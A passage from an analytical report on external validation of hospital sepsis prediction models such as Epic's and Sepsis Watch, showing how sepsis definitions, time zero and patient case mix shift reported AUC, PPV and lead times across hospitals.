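The formula is also useful for a study that reports no AUC. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits in 2023 to the emergency departments of two public hospitals in Houston, Texas. They defined sepsis by Sepsis-3 and used a threshold of 6, as in Michigan. They calculated the results twice, first counting an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, and then counting it as correct if sepsis occurred at any time during the hospital visit.

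| | Greenville | Michigan | Houston, whole visit | Houston, within six hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of sepsis | Diagnosis codes | CDC criteria, and codes with clinical signs | Sepsis-3 | Sepsis-3 |
| Threshold | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Share counted as sepsis | 10.2% | 6.6% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 33% | 41.5% | 14.7% |
| Specificity | 81% | 83% | 96.5% | 95.3% |
| PPV | 34% | 12% | 31.4% | 7.6% |
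| AUC from alerts alone | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The two Houston columns describe the same 7,183 visits with alerts. Over the whole visit, 2,253 of these patients had sepsis. Only 550 developed it within six hours after the alert, so the other 1,703 count as false alarms in the six-hour column. The 3,180 patients with sepsis and no alert count as missed in both columns. Narrowing the window lowers the AUC calculated from the alerts from 0.69 to 0.55, even though the model, hospital and patients are the same.

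In half of the 2,253 visits, the alert came after sepsis had begun. The median lead time was zero minutes, and Ostermayer and colleagues conclude that the alert did little to help physicians.

Houston's results also reflect how the hospitals delivered the alert. It appeared only when a clinician opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6. A patient with a high score whose chart stayed closed would have counted as having no alert. This may be one reason only 5% of Houston visits had an alert, compared with 18% of Michigan hospitalizations at the same threshold. Another is that the Michigan patients had all been admitted, whereas Houston's included everyone who came through the emergency department.

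Ostermayer and colleagues suggest that their patients, most of them Hispanic or Black and many poor, differed from those on whom Epic built the model. They also state that Epic originally classified sepsis by lactate, a blood test that can show poor oxygen supply to the tissues. Singh instead describes a definition based on billing codes and the timing of treatment. Researchers who have tested the model closely describe Epic's definition differently, which makes it hard for an outsider to reproduce Epic's AUC.

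A high AUC at one hospital doesn't show whether patients there benefit. Cull and colleagues studied patients at Greenville who scored 5 or more and had not yet received suitable antibiotics. Mortality among these patients fell from 24.3% before the hospital switched on its alerts to 15.9% afterward. The study had no parallel control group, so other changes in care could have contributed, and they call their result hypothesis-generating.

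### Several hospitals under one rule

The studies in Greenville, Michigan and Houston differed in too many ways to show how much of the variation comes from the hospitals themselves, but studies that apply one rule at several hospitals can measure this.

A 2023 research letter tested version 1 of Epic's model at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more cancer patients, according to Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One likely reason is that these hospitals have many very ill patients without sepsis, whom a model can easily mistake for sepsis cases. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined the nine hospitals' results with those of two other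 studies and found an AUC of 0.65, well below the bottom of Epic's range.

Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of four health systems is more informative because it ran both versions of Epic's model on the same patients. It covered 227,091 adult emergency department and hospital visits between August 2023 and March 2025. Each health system contributed continuous data from when it switched to version 2. After the switch, version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 kept calculating scores in the background.

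All four systems identified sepsis with the same automated version of Sepsis-3 and discarded scores recorded after time zero. The table gives specificity and PPV at the threshold where version 2 detected 60% of cases.

| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hospital | One academic center | One academic center | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
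| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cases beginning in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

(A safety-net hospital treats patients whether or not they can pay.)

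Chance does not plausibly explain the differences in AUC, because each system had so many visits that its 95% confidence interval extends only about 0.01 either side of the estimate. Those intervals apply only to the systems already tested, and the uncertainty about an untested system is much larger. If these four were a random sample of American health systems, a rough 95% prediction interval for the AUC at a fifth would run from 0.62 to 0.97. (The calculation uses the log-odds of the four AUCs, which keeps the interval below 1.) Four values are too few to take those limits literally, but the width of the interval suggests that one hospital's AUC is a poor guide to another's.

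AUCs varied more across the four systems Wong and colleagues studied (0.82 to 0.92, a spread of 0.10) than across Epic's own three sites for version 2 (0.83 to 0.86, a spread of 0.03). Wong and colleagues describe the two ranges as consistent, and their midpoints are similar, but Michigan fell below Epic's range and both Emory and MetroHealth were above it. A buyer who read Epic's range as the likely limits for a new customer would have been wrong at three of the four systems.

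The hospitals differ more in practice than in AUC. To catch the same 60% of cases, Michigan would have to flag about 19% of all visits and MetroHealth about 5%. The threshold needed to catch 60% also varies. In Michigan it is 14, so version 2 would catch fewer than 60% of cases there at 25, Epic's suggested starting point. At the other three systems, a threshold of 25 would catch at least 60%. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases, or get far more alerts, than it had planned for.

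Wong and colleagues think the AUC varied because version 2 is better at finding sepsis that begins before a patient reaches the hospital than sepsis that develops during a stay, when patients tend to be more complicated. The results fit this explanation. The AUCs were highest at Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases began in the emergency department. They were lower at Michigan and Oregon, which are referral centers whose patients stayed longer and had more sepsis. But Wong and colleagues did not calculate separate AUCs for emergency, ward and intensive-care patients, so they could not test the idea directly. With only four systems, any difference between the two referral centers and the other two might be responsible.

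Local training complicates the comparison because the four AUCs belong to four somewhat different models, and one system might have had better training data than another. Version 1 avoids this problem because its weights were the same everywhere. On the same visits, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The definition of sepsis and the method of testing were also identical, so the whole difference of 0.19 comes from the patients, the care they received and how each hospital recorded it.

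Michigan's AUC of 0.63 in 2021 was 0.20 below the top of Epic's range, and the researchers attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. But version 1's AUC varied by almost as much across the four systems when the definition stayed the same. At the best of them, it slightly exceeded the top of Epic's range, even under a clinical definition and with later scores removed. Epic's definition may still have inflated its figures, but a favorable choice of hospitals could have produced the same numbers.

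The improvement in AUC at Michigan, from 0.63 in the 2021 study to 0.82 in the 2026 one, also cannot be credited entirely to version 2, because the later study used a different definition of sepsis, included people who only visited the emergency department, and took place about five years after the first. A fair comparison tests both versions on the same visits. In that comparison, at a sensitivity of 60%, PPV ranged from 7% to 14% for version 1 and from 13% to 26% for version 2, so staff using version 2 would have to evaluate roughly half as many patients to find a case.

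Version 2 also varied less between health systems than version 1 did. Local training may have helped by adjusting the model to each hospital's patients and records, but version 2 also uses a different type of algorithm and different inputs. Wong and colleagues could not separate these effects because all four health systems had trained their models locally and nobody ran a copy without local training for comparison.

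### A model from North Carolina in Ohio

Sepsis Watch's performance appears to have dropped less at new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits to the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in northeast Ohio. Duke had built the model from 2014 and 2015 records, and the Ohio visits took place in 2020 and 2021. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four sites.

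Sepsis Watch put 9.4% of pairs in the wrong order at the site with the lowest AUC and 4.0% at the site with the highest. Valan and colleagues describe the AUC as varying little between sites, but these errors were more than twice as common at the first site as at the second.

The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives the results for each department. The Akron City and Barberton departments are attached to hospitals, while the Green and Wadsworth departments are freestanding.

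| Emergency department | Visits with sepsis | AUC | AUPRC | PPV at 60% sensitivity | Sensitivity at 20% PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 3.8% | 0.919 | 0.252 | 24% | 76% |
| Barberton | 3.7% | 0.906 | 0.248 | 23% | 71% |
| Green | 1.1% | 0.960 | 0.177 | 16% | 27% |
| Wadsworth | 1.9% | 0.928 | 0.216 | 20% | 61% |

Green has the highest AUC but the lowest AUPRC, because sepsis is rarest there. If Summa Health required one in five alerts to be correct, Sepsis Watch would catch 76% of cases at Akron City but only 27% at Green (last column).

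Whether Sepsis Watch lost accuracy when it moved from Duke to Ohio depends on which earlier result is used for comparison. At Duke, its AUC was 0.88 on patients held back from the development data and 0.94 on patients from a later period. The Ohio AUC for all four departments combined, 0.92, falls between the two. Elsewhere in the preprint, Valan and colleagues give the original AUC as 0.83, which makes the Ohio result look like a large improvement. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of moving the model, because the patients and the period also changed.

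The small spread in Ohio is also not good evidence that Sepsis Watch adapts to new hospitals better than Epic's model does. All four departments belong to one health system in one part of the state. Valan and colleagues looked only at the first 36 hours of visits that began in an emergency department, so they left out most of the sepsis that develops during a long stay. They also used Duke's own definition of sepsis. Epic's model was tested at referral centers, community hospitals and a safety-net hospital in four states, on patients at any point in their stay.

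The study wasn't independent of the developers, either. Most of its authors work at Duke, and three work at Cohere Med, a company in California. They acknowledge that they did not compare Sepsis Watch with Epic's model or TREWS. Doing so would have required further contracts and possibly fees.

### One product's spread and the gaps between vendors

The makers' AUCs in the previous section ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, a difference of 0.19. When one team tested version 1 of Epic's model at four health systems using the same rule, its highest and lowest AUCs also differed by 0.19.

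| Product | Where tested | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, in Wong and colleagues | Four health systems | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| ImmunoScore, in Watson and colleagues | Seven hospitals | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Epic version 2, in Wong and colleagues | Four health systems | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Sepsis Watch, in Valan and colleagues | Four emergency departments | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

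These differences are not a ranking of how reliably the products work in new hospitals. A study will generally find a wider spread if its hospitals are more varied, or if it has fewer patients per hospital, which gives chance more influence. ImmunoScore's seven hospitals had only 6,027 patients between them, so some of its spread is probably due to chance.

Buyers often have to interpret gaps smaller than any of these except the last. ImmunoScore's overall AUC of 0.82 is 0.02 to 0.06 below the AUCs that Epic reported to Dutta and colleagues for version 2. Version 2's AUC differs by 0.10 between Michigan and MetroHealth. Even if both vendors had used the same definition of sepsis and the same kind of patients, differences between the test hospitals could easily produce a gap of 0.06.

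Some products are surely better than others, and testing them on the same patients can show which, as it did for Epic's two versions. Version 2 had the higher AUC at all four health systems, but version 1's AUC at its best system (0.84) was higher than version 2's at its worst (0.82). If different companies had sold the two versions and each had published only that one result, a hospital choosing by AUC would have bought version 1.

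## What counts as sepsis, and when it starts

The four-system study of Epic's model applied one definition of sepsis across different hospitals. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC of version 2 of the model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition used, even though the hospitals, patients and scores were the same.

Four kinds of rule are commonly used to identify sepsis. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, Medicare uses SEP-1 to check hospitals' care, and the CDC designed the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) to count cases nationally. The fourth kind uses the diagnosis codes on hospital bills.

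### One patient under four rules

Suppose the woman with the cough arrives at noon. At 12:10 a nurse records a temperature of 38.4°C, a pulse of 104, 24 breaths a minute and mild confusion. At 13:30 the laboratory reports a high white-cell count and a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, up from her usual 1.0, which suggests her kidneys are working less well. Her Epic score reaches 31 then. A doctor writes "possible pneumonia" at 14:00, a nurse draws blood cultures at 14:30, and she receives her first antibiotic at 15:00. At 17:00 her blood pressure falls to 86/50, then recovers with fluids. She takes antibiotics for six days and goes home with a final diagnosis of pneumonia and acute kidney injury.

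*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) requires a suspected infection, meaning a culture and an antibiotic close together. The antibiotic must follow within 72 hours if the culture comes first, and the culture must follow within 24 hours if the antibiotic comes first. The patient's SOFA score must also rise by at least two points between 48 hours before the suspicion and 24 hours after it. SOFA gives zero to four points for each of six systems: lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. The woman gets one point for confusion and one for creatinine. Her doctors know of no earlier organ trouble, so her baseline is zero and she has sepsis.

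Sepsis-3 has no official time zero. Dutta and colleagues use the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, which for her is the culture at 14:30.

The main argument for Sepsis-3 is that it identifies patients at high risk of death. Singer and colleagues used data from 1.3 million hospital encounters in Pennsylvania, about 149,000 of them with suspected infection. Among the intensive-care patients, SOFA predicted death with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for the SIRS criteria, an older set of signs of inflammation. Outside intensive care, the difference was small (0.79 compared with 0.76). Roughly 10% of patients with suspected infection and a SOFA score of 2 or more died. But predicting death does not establish that an infection caused the organ damage, and Dutta and colleagues note that the Sepsis-3 infection rule admits more false cases than the ASE rule.

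Medicare uses SEP-1, which dates from 2015, to check whether hospitals treat severe sepsis on time, and the measure now counts in a program that ties hospital payments to quality (Ford, Morrison and colleagues, 2025, *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*). A patient qualifies with a documented suspicion of infection, at least two SIRS criteria and a sign of organ dysfunction, all within six hours of each other. The SIRS criteria are an abnormal temperature, a fast pulse, fast breathing and an abnormal white-cell count. The woman has all four by 13:30, but SEP-1 does not count confusion as a sign of organ dysfunction, and her creatinine is below its cutoff of 2.0. She qualifies only when her systolic pressure drops below 90 at 17:00, which is therefore time zero.

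SEP-1 matters to hospitals because Medicare judges their care by it. The criteria are also mostly routine measurements, but many hospital patients meet the SIRS criteria without ever having an infection. The SIRS criteria also miss real cases. Singer and colleagues cite intensive-care data from Australia and New Zealand in which one in eight patients with infection and new organ failure had fewer than two of the four signs.

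Staff who apply SEP-1 by reading charts often disagree about when sepsis began. In *Variability in determining sepsis time zero and bundle compliance rates* (Rhee, Brown and colleagues, 2018), three reviewers assessed 80 cases and agreed on time zero to within a minute in only 29. A minute is a strict test, but the share of cases judged to meet the treatment standard also ranged from 11% to 23%, depending on the reviewer. The automated version that Dutta and colleagues used avoids this disagreement because a computer applies its rule the same way every time, but that version differs somewhat from Medicare's measure.

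ASE requires a culture and at least four days of antibiotics that begin around the same time, with exceptions for some patients who die or leave sooner. The patient must also have a marked sign of organ dysfunction, such as starting on a ventilator or vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), a doubling of creatinine or bilirubin, or a halving of the platelet count. The woman's creatinine rose by only 40% and fluids restored her blood pressure, so she does not have sepsis under ASE. She would have met the definition if she had needed a vasopressor at 17:00.

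The CDC (2017) dates an event on its reporting form to the day of the culture or the first qualifying day of antibiotics, whichever is earlier. A date is precise enough for counting cases but not for measuring a lead time of a few hours. Dutta and colleagues instead use the time of the earliest qualifying culture, antibiotic or organ dysfunction, which would be 14:30 for the woman if she had needed the vasopressor.

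The four-day requirement excludes many patients whose doctors start antibiotics as a precaution and stop when the tests come back clear. Changes in hospital billing also can't easily distort the rule's results. According to the CDC's *Hospital Toolkit for Adult Sepsis Surveillance*, billing codes showed sepsis becoming more common and less deadly from 2009 to 2014, but its incidence and mortality held steady under a definition based on clinical data.

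ASE misses some sepsis cases. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* gives its sensitivity as 70% and its specificity as 98%, and reports 89% and 99% for an automated version of Sepsis-3 in Sweden. Those figures come from separate studies, so they do not show which rule is more accurate. According to the review, ASE's ventilator and vasopressor criteria are also more likely to identify patients who are eligible for aggressive treatment and can get an intensive-care bed. A frail patient who declines ventilation and vasopressors might never be counted as a sepsis case.

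Billing codes come last, because a coder assigns them after discharge, based on the doctors' notes. Singer and colleagues recommend code R65.20 for sepsis and R65.21 for septic shock. The woman's doctors never wrote "sepsis", so she gets neither. *Sepsis in silico* (Al-Sultani, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) describes several other strategies, including the Angus method, which accepts any infection code plus an organ-dysfunction code from the same stay. Codes for pneumonia and acute kidney injury could make her a sepsis case under that method.

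Diagnosis codes are inexpensive, exist for almost every hospital stay and need no laboratory data. They also reflect the judgment of doctors who saw how the illness turned out. Al-Sultani and colleagues find them specific but not sensitive, since a coder can miss a case if the doctor records only the infection. Higher payments for sepsis give hospitals a reason to code it more often. As in the Greenville study, the codes do not provide a time zero.

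| Rule | Does she have sepsis? | Time zero | Her alert at 13:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, as timed by Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 14:30 | Correct, 1 hour early |
| SEP-1 | Yes | 17:00 | Correct, 3.5 hours early |
| ASE | No | None | False alarm |
| Billing, explicit sepsis codes | No | None | False alarm |
| Billing, Angus method | Yes | None | Correct, but lead time unknown |

### The same scores under three definitions

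Dutta and colleagues applied the first three rules to nearly 200,000 real visits. From March 17 to August 31, 2024, they ran one locally trained copy of version 2 of Epic's model at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals (two academic centers, five community hospitals and two small critical access hospitals). The model stored its scores in the record but clinicians never saw them, so its alerts could not prompt the cultures and antibiotics that help determine who counts as a case.

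The study included 198,494 adult visits, after excluding 8,995 that lasted less than an hour. About two thirds were emergency visits that ended without admission. The model was trained on the Sepsis-3 definition and did not change during the study. Each visit counts once in the table. The PPVs and lead times use the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for each definition.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
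|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Deaths in hospital among cases | 14% | 22% | 19% |
| Median time from arrival to time zero | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AUPRC divided by share with sepsis | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |
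| Average calibration error | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

(The printed number of deaths under Sepsis-3 does not match the 14%, so that percentage is less certain than the other two.)

An evaluator could cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 15% to 6% by replacing ASE with SEP-1, using the same software and patients. This 0.09 difference in AUC is larger than the gap between the AUCs reported for ImmunoScore and Epic's version 2.

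Which definition gives the best results depends on the measure. SEP-1 has the highest AUC and the longest lead time, while Sepsis-3 has the highest AUPRC and PPV and the smallest calibration error. In their summary, Dutta and colleagues report the highest performance for Sepsis-3, which is true of some measures but not of the AUC.

Sepsis-3 owes its lead in PPV to having more cases. At the threshold used for the table, the model caught 82.4% of Sepsis-3 cases and flagged 19.3% of non-cases. If only 1.2% of visits had involved sepsis, as under SEP-1, the same two rates would give a PPV of

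(0.824 × 0.012) / (0.824 × 0.012 + 0.193 × 0.988) = 4.9%,

which is lower than SEP-1's 6.8%. The AUPRC shows the same pattern once it is divided by the share of visits with sepsis.

The model was trained on Sepsis-3 but ranks patients better under SEP-1. One likely reason is that SEP-1 cases are sicker, as their death rate suggests, and so easier to tell apart from other patients. Another likely reason is that SEP-1 cases begin later. The median SEP-1 case began 5.8 hours after arrival, which gave the score time to rise. The median ASE case began after 1.7 hours, so the model had little time to produce a high score, whereas a patient without sepsis could reach one at any point in the stay. Dutta and colleagues did not test these explanations.

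The study covers one model in one health system, and another product might do best under a different definition. It also uses the existing ASE criteria, although a revision is being considered. To check the automated rules, the researchers reviewed 35 patient records, which is enough to catch gross errors but a small sample for judging how accurately each rule finds sepsis.

Two equal AUCs can also come from different groups of cases. In *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* (2025), a team from Siemens Healthineers and Duke University studied 96,992 patients admitted through an emergency department. Of these, 10,175 had sepsis under Sepsis-3, but only 5,308 of those (52%) also had it under ASE. The others were more likely to have chronic kidney or liver disease or clotting disorders, which can raise the SOFA score without any infection. The team trained one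 neural network on each definition, and both reached an AUC of 0.88. A buyer comparing those two figures could not tell that the definitions disagreed about almost half of the Sepsis-3 cases.

### Different versions of Sepsis-3

Even studies that name Sepsis-3 as their definition are not fully comparable, because researchers turn it into computer code in different ways. For example, they measure the required rise in SOFA from different baselines. *Descriptors of Sepsis Using the Sepsis-3 Criteria*, a British study, assumes a baseline of zero for everyone entering intensive care. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit*, an early study of Dascena's InSight, uses the score at the start of the 72-hour window. *Correlation of clinical sepsis definitions with microbiological characteristics* uses the patient's best values from the previous three months.

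Suppose a man with chronic kidney disease always has a creatinine of 2.5 mg/dL, which is worth two SOFA points. He comes to hospital with a skin infection, and his doctors take cultures and give antibiotics. He has sepsis if his baseline SOFA score is assumed to be zero, but not if the baseline is taken from his own earlier values. Singer and colleagues say that known organ disease should count toward the baseline, but a program can do this only if it can find the disease in the record.

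Studies also differ in the evidence of infection they require. The British study requires a new or stronger antibiotic but no culture, while the study with the three-month baseline requires a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, much as ASE does. Outside intensive care, *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* replaces SOFA with qSOFA, a shorter bedside score based on fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state.

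Missing data can shift time zero or remove a case. The Siemens and Duke team left the brain component out of SOFA because its emergency records lacked the standard coma scale. Without that component, the woman with the cough would have only one point at 13:30. She would gain her second at 17:00, when her blood pressure fell, so her organ dysfunction would appear to start three and a half hours later. The lung component needs a measurement of oxygen in arterial blood, which nobody took in her case. The British study scores missing components as zero, which in effect assumes that the unmeasured organ is healthy.

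Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, measured how much the definition of sepsis onset affects the AUC. Using intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, they compared three definitions of onset: the time when the SOFA score has risen by two points, the time of the first culture or antibiotic, and whichever of those is earlier. For each definition, they trained a boosted-tree model, a neural network and a survival model, which predicts when an event will happen. Every hour, each model estimated patients' risk of sepsis within six hours.

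| Time zero | Boosted trees | Neural network | Survival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA has risen by two | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| First culture or antibiotic | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Whichever is earlier | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

The boosted trees have the highest AUC in every row. But the survival model would have looked better if one paper had tested it with time zero set at the first culture or antibiotic (0.844) and another had tested the boosted trees with time zero set at the earlier of the two times (0.829). Changing time zero moved a model's AUC by as much as 0.064, more than the largest difference between models in any row (0.049).

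Much of this effect on the AUC arose because the choice of time zero changed which patients were in the test. Cohen and colleagues excluded anyone whose sepsis began within four hours of entering intensive care, so an earlier time zero removed more patients. When they applied the strictest exclusion to all three readings, the largest gap shrank from 0.040 to 0.022 for the boosted trees and from 0.063 to 0.012 for the neural network.

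Accepting cultures of fluids other than blood lowered all nine AUCs by 0.01 to 0.04. Changing the length of the window for the rise in SOFA had little effect on the AUCs, even though it changed the number of cases considerably. The test sets contained only 140 to 317 intensive-care admissions, so these effects could differ in size across a whole hospital.

### Time zero and the time to treat

A model can predict time zero accurately and still alert staff too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025), 153 clinicians at three medical centers read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8).

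If the same gap applied to the patients in Dutta and colleagues' study, where the median lead time was 3.4 hours, a typical correct alert would arrive more than three hours after clinicians would have wanted to start treatment. This calculation is only illustrative, because the two studies had different patients and may have timed onset differently. The survey probably also made early treatment look easier than it is. All eight patients had sepsis, so clinicians who favored early antibiotics could not be wrong about the diagnosis. On a busy ward, clinicians also see many patients who look similar but turn out not to have sepsis.

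A time zero set at the first culture or antibiotic records when staff acted, which may be long after the illness began. A patient with sepsis who receives neither, even one who dies, counts as a non-case under both Sepsis-3 and ASE, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. SEP-1 also depends on recognition, because a clinician has to document the suspected infection.

These missing cases can make a model look better than it is. Suppose staff recognize nine in ten patients with sepsis, and the model ranks those patients above 88% of non-cases on average. The remaining tenth have unusual symptoms, so staff miss them, although they might have benefited most from an early warning. The model ranks them above only 60% of non-cases. Its AUC for all patients with sepsis is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.60, or about 0.85, but a study that counts only the recognized cases would report about 0.88.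 Counting the unrecognized patients as non-cases would barely change that figure, because the group of non-cases is much larger.

Physicians who read whole records can find sepsis that nobody treated, as reviewers could in the FDA studies of TREWS and ImmunoScore. But their judgments vary, and the work is slow. Al-Sultani and colleagues describe a project in which a committee of 18 specialists classified 375 emergency visits. Dutta and colleagues had more than 500 times as many visits, too many to classify without an automated rule.

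## Which patients are in the sample

Two tests that define sepsis the same way can still produce different AUCs if they include different patients. Dutta and colleagues reported that, under the Sepsis-3 definition, version 2 of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham had an AUC of 0.92 for visits that ended in the emergency department and 0.75 for patients admitted from it.

A sample's case mix is how sick its patients are, what other conditions they have and where in the hospital they are.

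### Easy and hard comparisons

Adding patients without sepsis to the sample leaves the AUC unchanged if they resemble the patients without sepsis already in it, but raises the AUC if they are easier to tell apart from the patients with sepsis.

A model might, on average, score a patient with sepsis higher than 98% of the patients without sepsis who go home from the emergency department, and higher than 75% of those admitted to the hospital. Its AUC for all patients is then the average of these two figures, weighted by the number of patients without sepsis in each group.

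| Share of non-cases who went home | Calculation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.75 | 0.82 |
| None | 1 × 0.75 | 0.75 |

All three rows use the same model. A vendor that tests it on everyone who comes to the emergency department could report an AUC of 0.91, while a competitor selling the same software could test it on admitted patients and report 0.75.

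The higher AUC would make almost no difference to the staff who answer the alerts. Suppose a sample has 100 cases and 900 admitted non-cases, and the alert threshold catches 60 of the cases but sets off false alarms for 225 of the non-cases. The PPV is then 21%. If the sample also includes 2,100 people who went home, 1% of whom triggered an alert, the AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.91, but the 21 additional false alarms lower the PPV to 20%.

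### Why a perfect model's AUC also depends on the patients

Even a model that predicts every patient's risk correctly can have a low AUC if the patients have similar risks. Suppose hospital A has 100 patients with a 10% risk of sepsis and 100 with a 50% risk, while hospital B has 100 with a 20% risk and 100 with a 40% risk. Each hospital can expect 60 cases and 140 non-cases.

With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of the share of cases in the high-risk group and the share of non-cases in the low-risk group, as with Greenville's alerts. At hospital A, the average of 50/60 and 90/140 is 0.74. At hospital B, the average of 40/60 and 80/140 is 0.62. Sepsis is equally common at both hospitals and every predicted risk is correct, so the AUC differs only because the risks are closer together at hospital B.

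Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) simulated this effect in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*. They built a model on one group of simulated patients and tested it on another. In the second group, the predictor was just as strongly related to the outcome but varied only three quarters as much. The median AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, although nothing was wrong with the model.

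They also simulated the opposite problem. The test patients varied 50% more than the original ones, but the predictor had a weaker effect. The two changes canceled out, and the AUC stayed at 0.92. If the model's predictions had been correct for these patients, the AUC would have been 0.96. A stable or falling AUC therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether a model has become less accurate.

A model can have a higher AUC among sicker patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a test of several models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centers in seven countries. At specialist cancer centers, 26% of the patients had a malignant tumor, compared with 10% elsewhere. The models' AUCs were higher at the specialist centers (0.90 to 0.95) than at the others (0.85 to 0.93). AUC depends on how distinct the cases are from the non-cases, and a specialist center may receive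 more advanced cancers that are easier to recognize.

### Emergency department, ward and intensive care

Dutta and colleagues' results by visit type, which count each visit once, show how much including patients who went home from the emergency department affects the AUC.

| Type of visit | Visits | Share with sepsis (Sepsis-3) | AUC, Sepsis-3 | AUPRC, Sepsis-3 | AUC, SEP-1 | AUC, ASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
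| Emergency department only | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 10.2% | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Admitted after planned surgery | 9,704 | 2.2% | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| All visits | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

(The total includes 1,397 obstetric admissions, which had only one case of sepsis under Sepsis-3.)

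Under the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) definition, the AUC was 0.85 for all visits but no higher than 0.69 for any type of admission. It exceeded 0.85 only for patients who were never admitted, and just six of them had sepsis. ASE requires four days of antibiotics, which rules out most people who go home the same day.

The overall AUC is so much higher because, in more than two thirds of the pairs, the model only had to score an admitted patient with sepsis above someone the doctors had not thought ill enough to admit. Nearly all the ASE cases were admitted patients, while 69% of the non-cases had gone home. Averaging the separate AUCs, weighted by the number of cases in each group, gives 0.68.

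The same thing happened to a lesser degree under Sepsis-3, where the overall AUC was 0.89. If cases outscored about 75% of admitted non-cases, they must have outscored about 95% of the non-cases who went home. These figures are close to the invented ones in the first row of the worked example.

The AUC was also lower for more urgent patients. In American emergency departments, a nurse usually assigns arriving patients a level on the Emergency Severity Index. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.95 for "less urgent" patients, 0.88 for "urgent" ones, 0.86 for "emergent" ones and 0.74 for those who needed immediate care. The share of patients with sepsis rose across these levels from 0.1% to 18.2%.

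The higher rate does not itself lower the AUC, but patients without sepsis who need immediate care are often very ill with something else. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guide to reporting studies across several hospitals or regions, notes that places with very different rates of a disease may also differ in case mix.

Dutta and colleagues also evaluated every score separately, counting a high score as correct if sepsis began within eight hours. With this method, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to "risk compression". Most intensive-care patients have abnormal vital signs or failing organs, so their risks vary less than those of emergency patients, who range from nearly well to dying.

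This explanation is plausible, but the three AUCs are not enough to confirm it, because the model may simply be worse at predicting sepsis in intensive care. Most of the visits in its training records probably ended in the emergency department, so it may have learned less about patients on ventilators. Dutta and colleagues did not separate the two explanations.

A lower AUC does not necessarily mean less useful alerts. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 18. At that threshold, alerts identified 69% of sepsis cases. The PPV was 19.5%, compared with 11.4% at the best-balanced threshold for all visits, because sepsis is more common among admitted patients. However, 36% of these admissions would trigger an alert, including about a third of the patients without sepsis.

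### Sepsis on arrival and sepsis that begins in hospital

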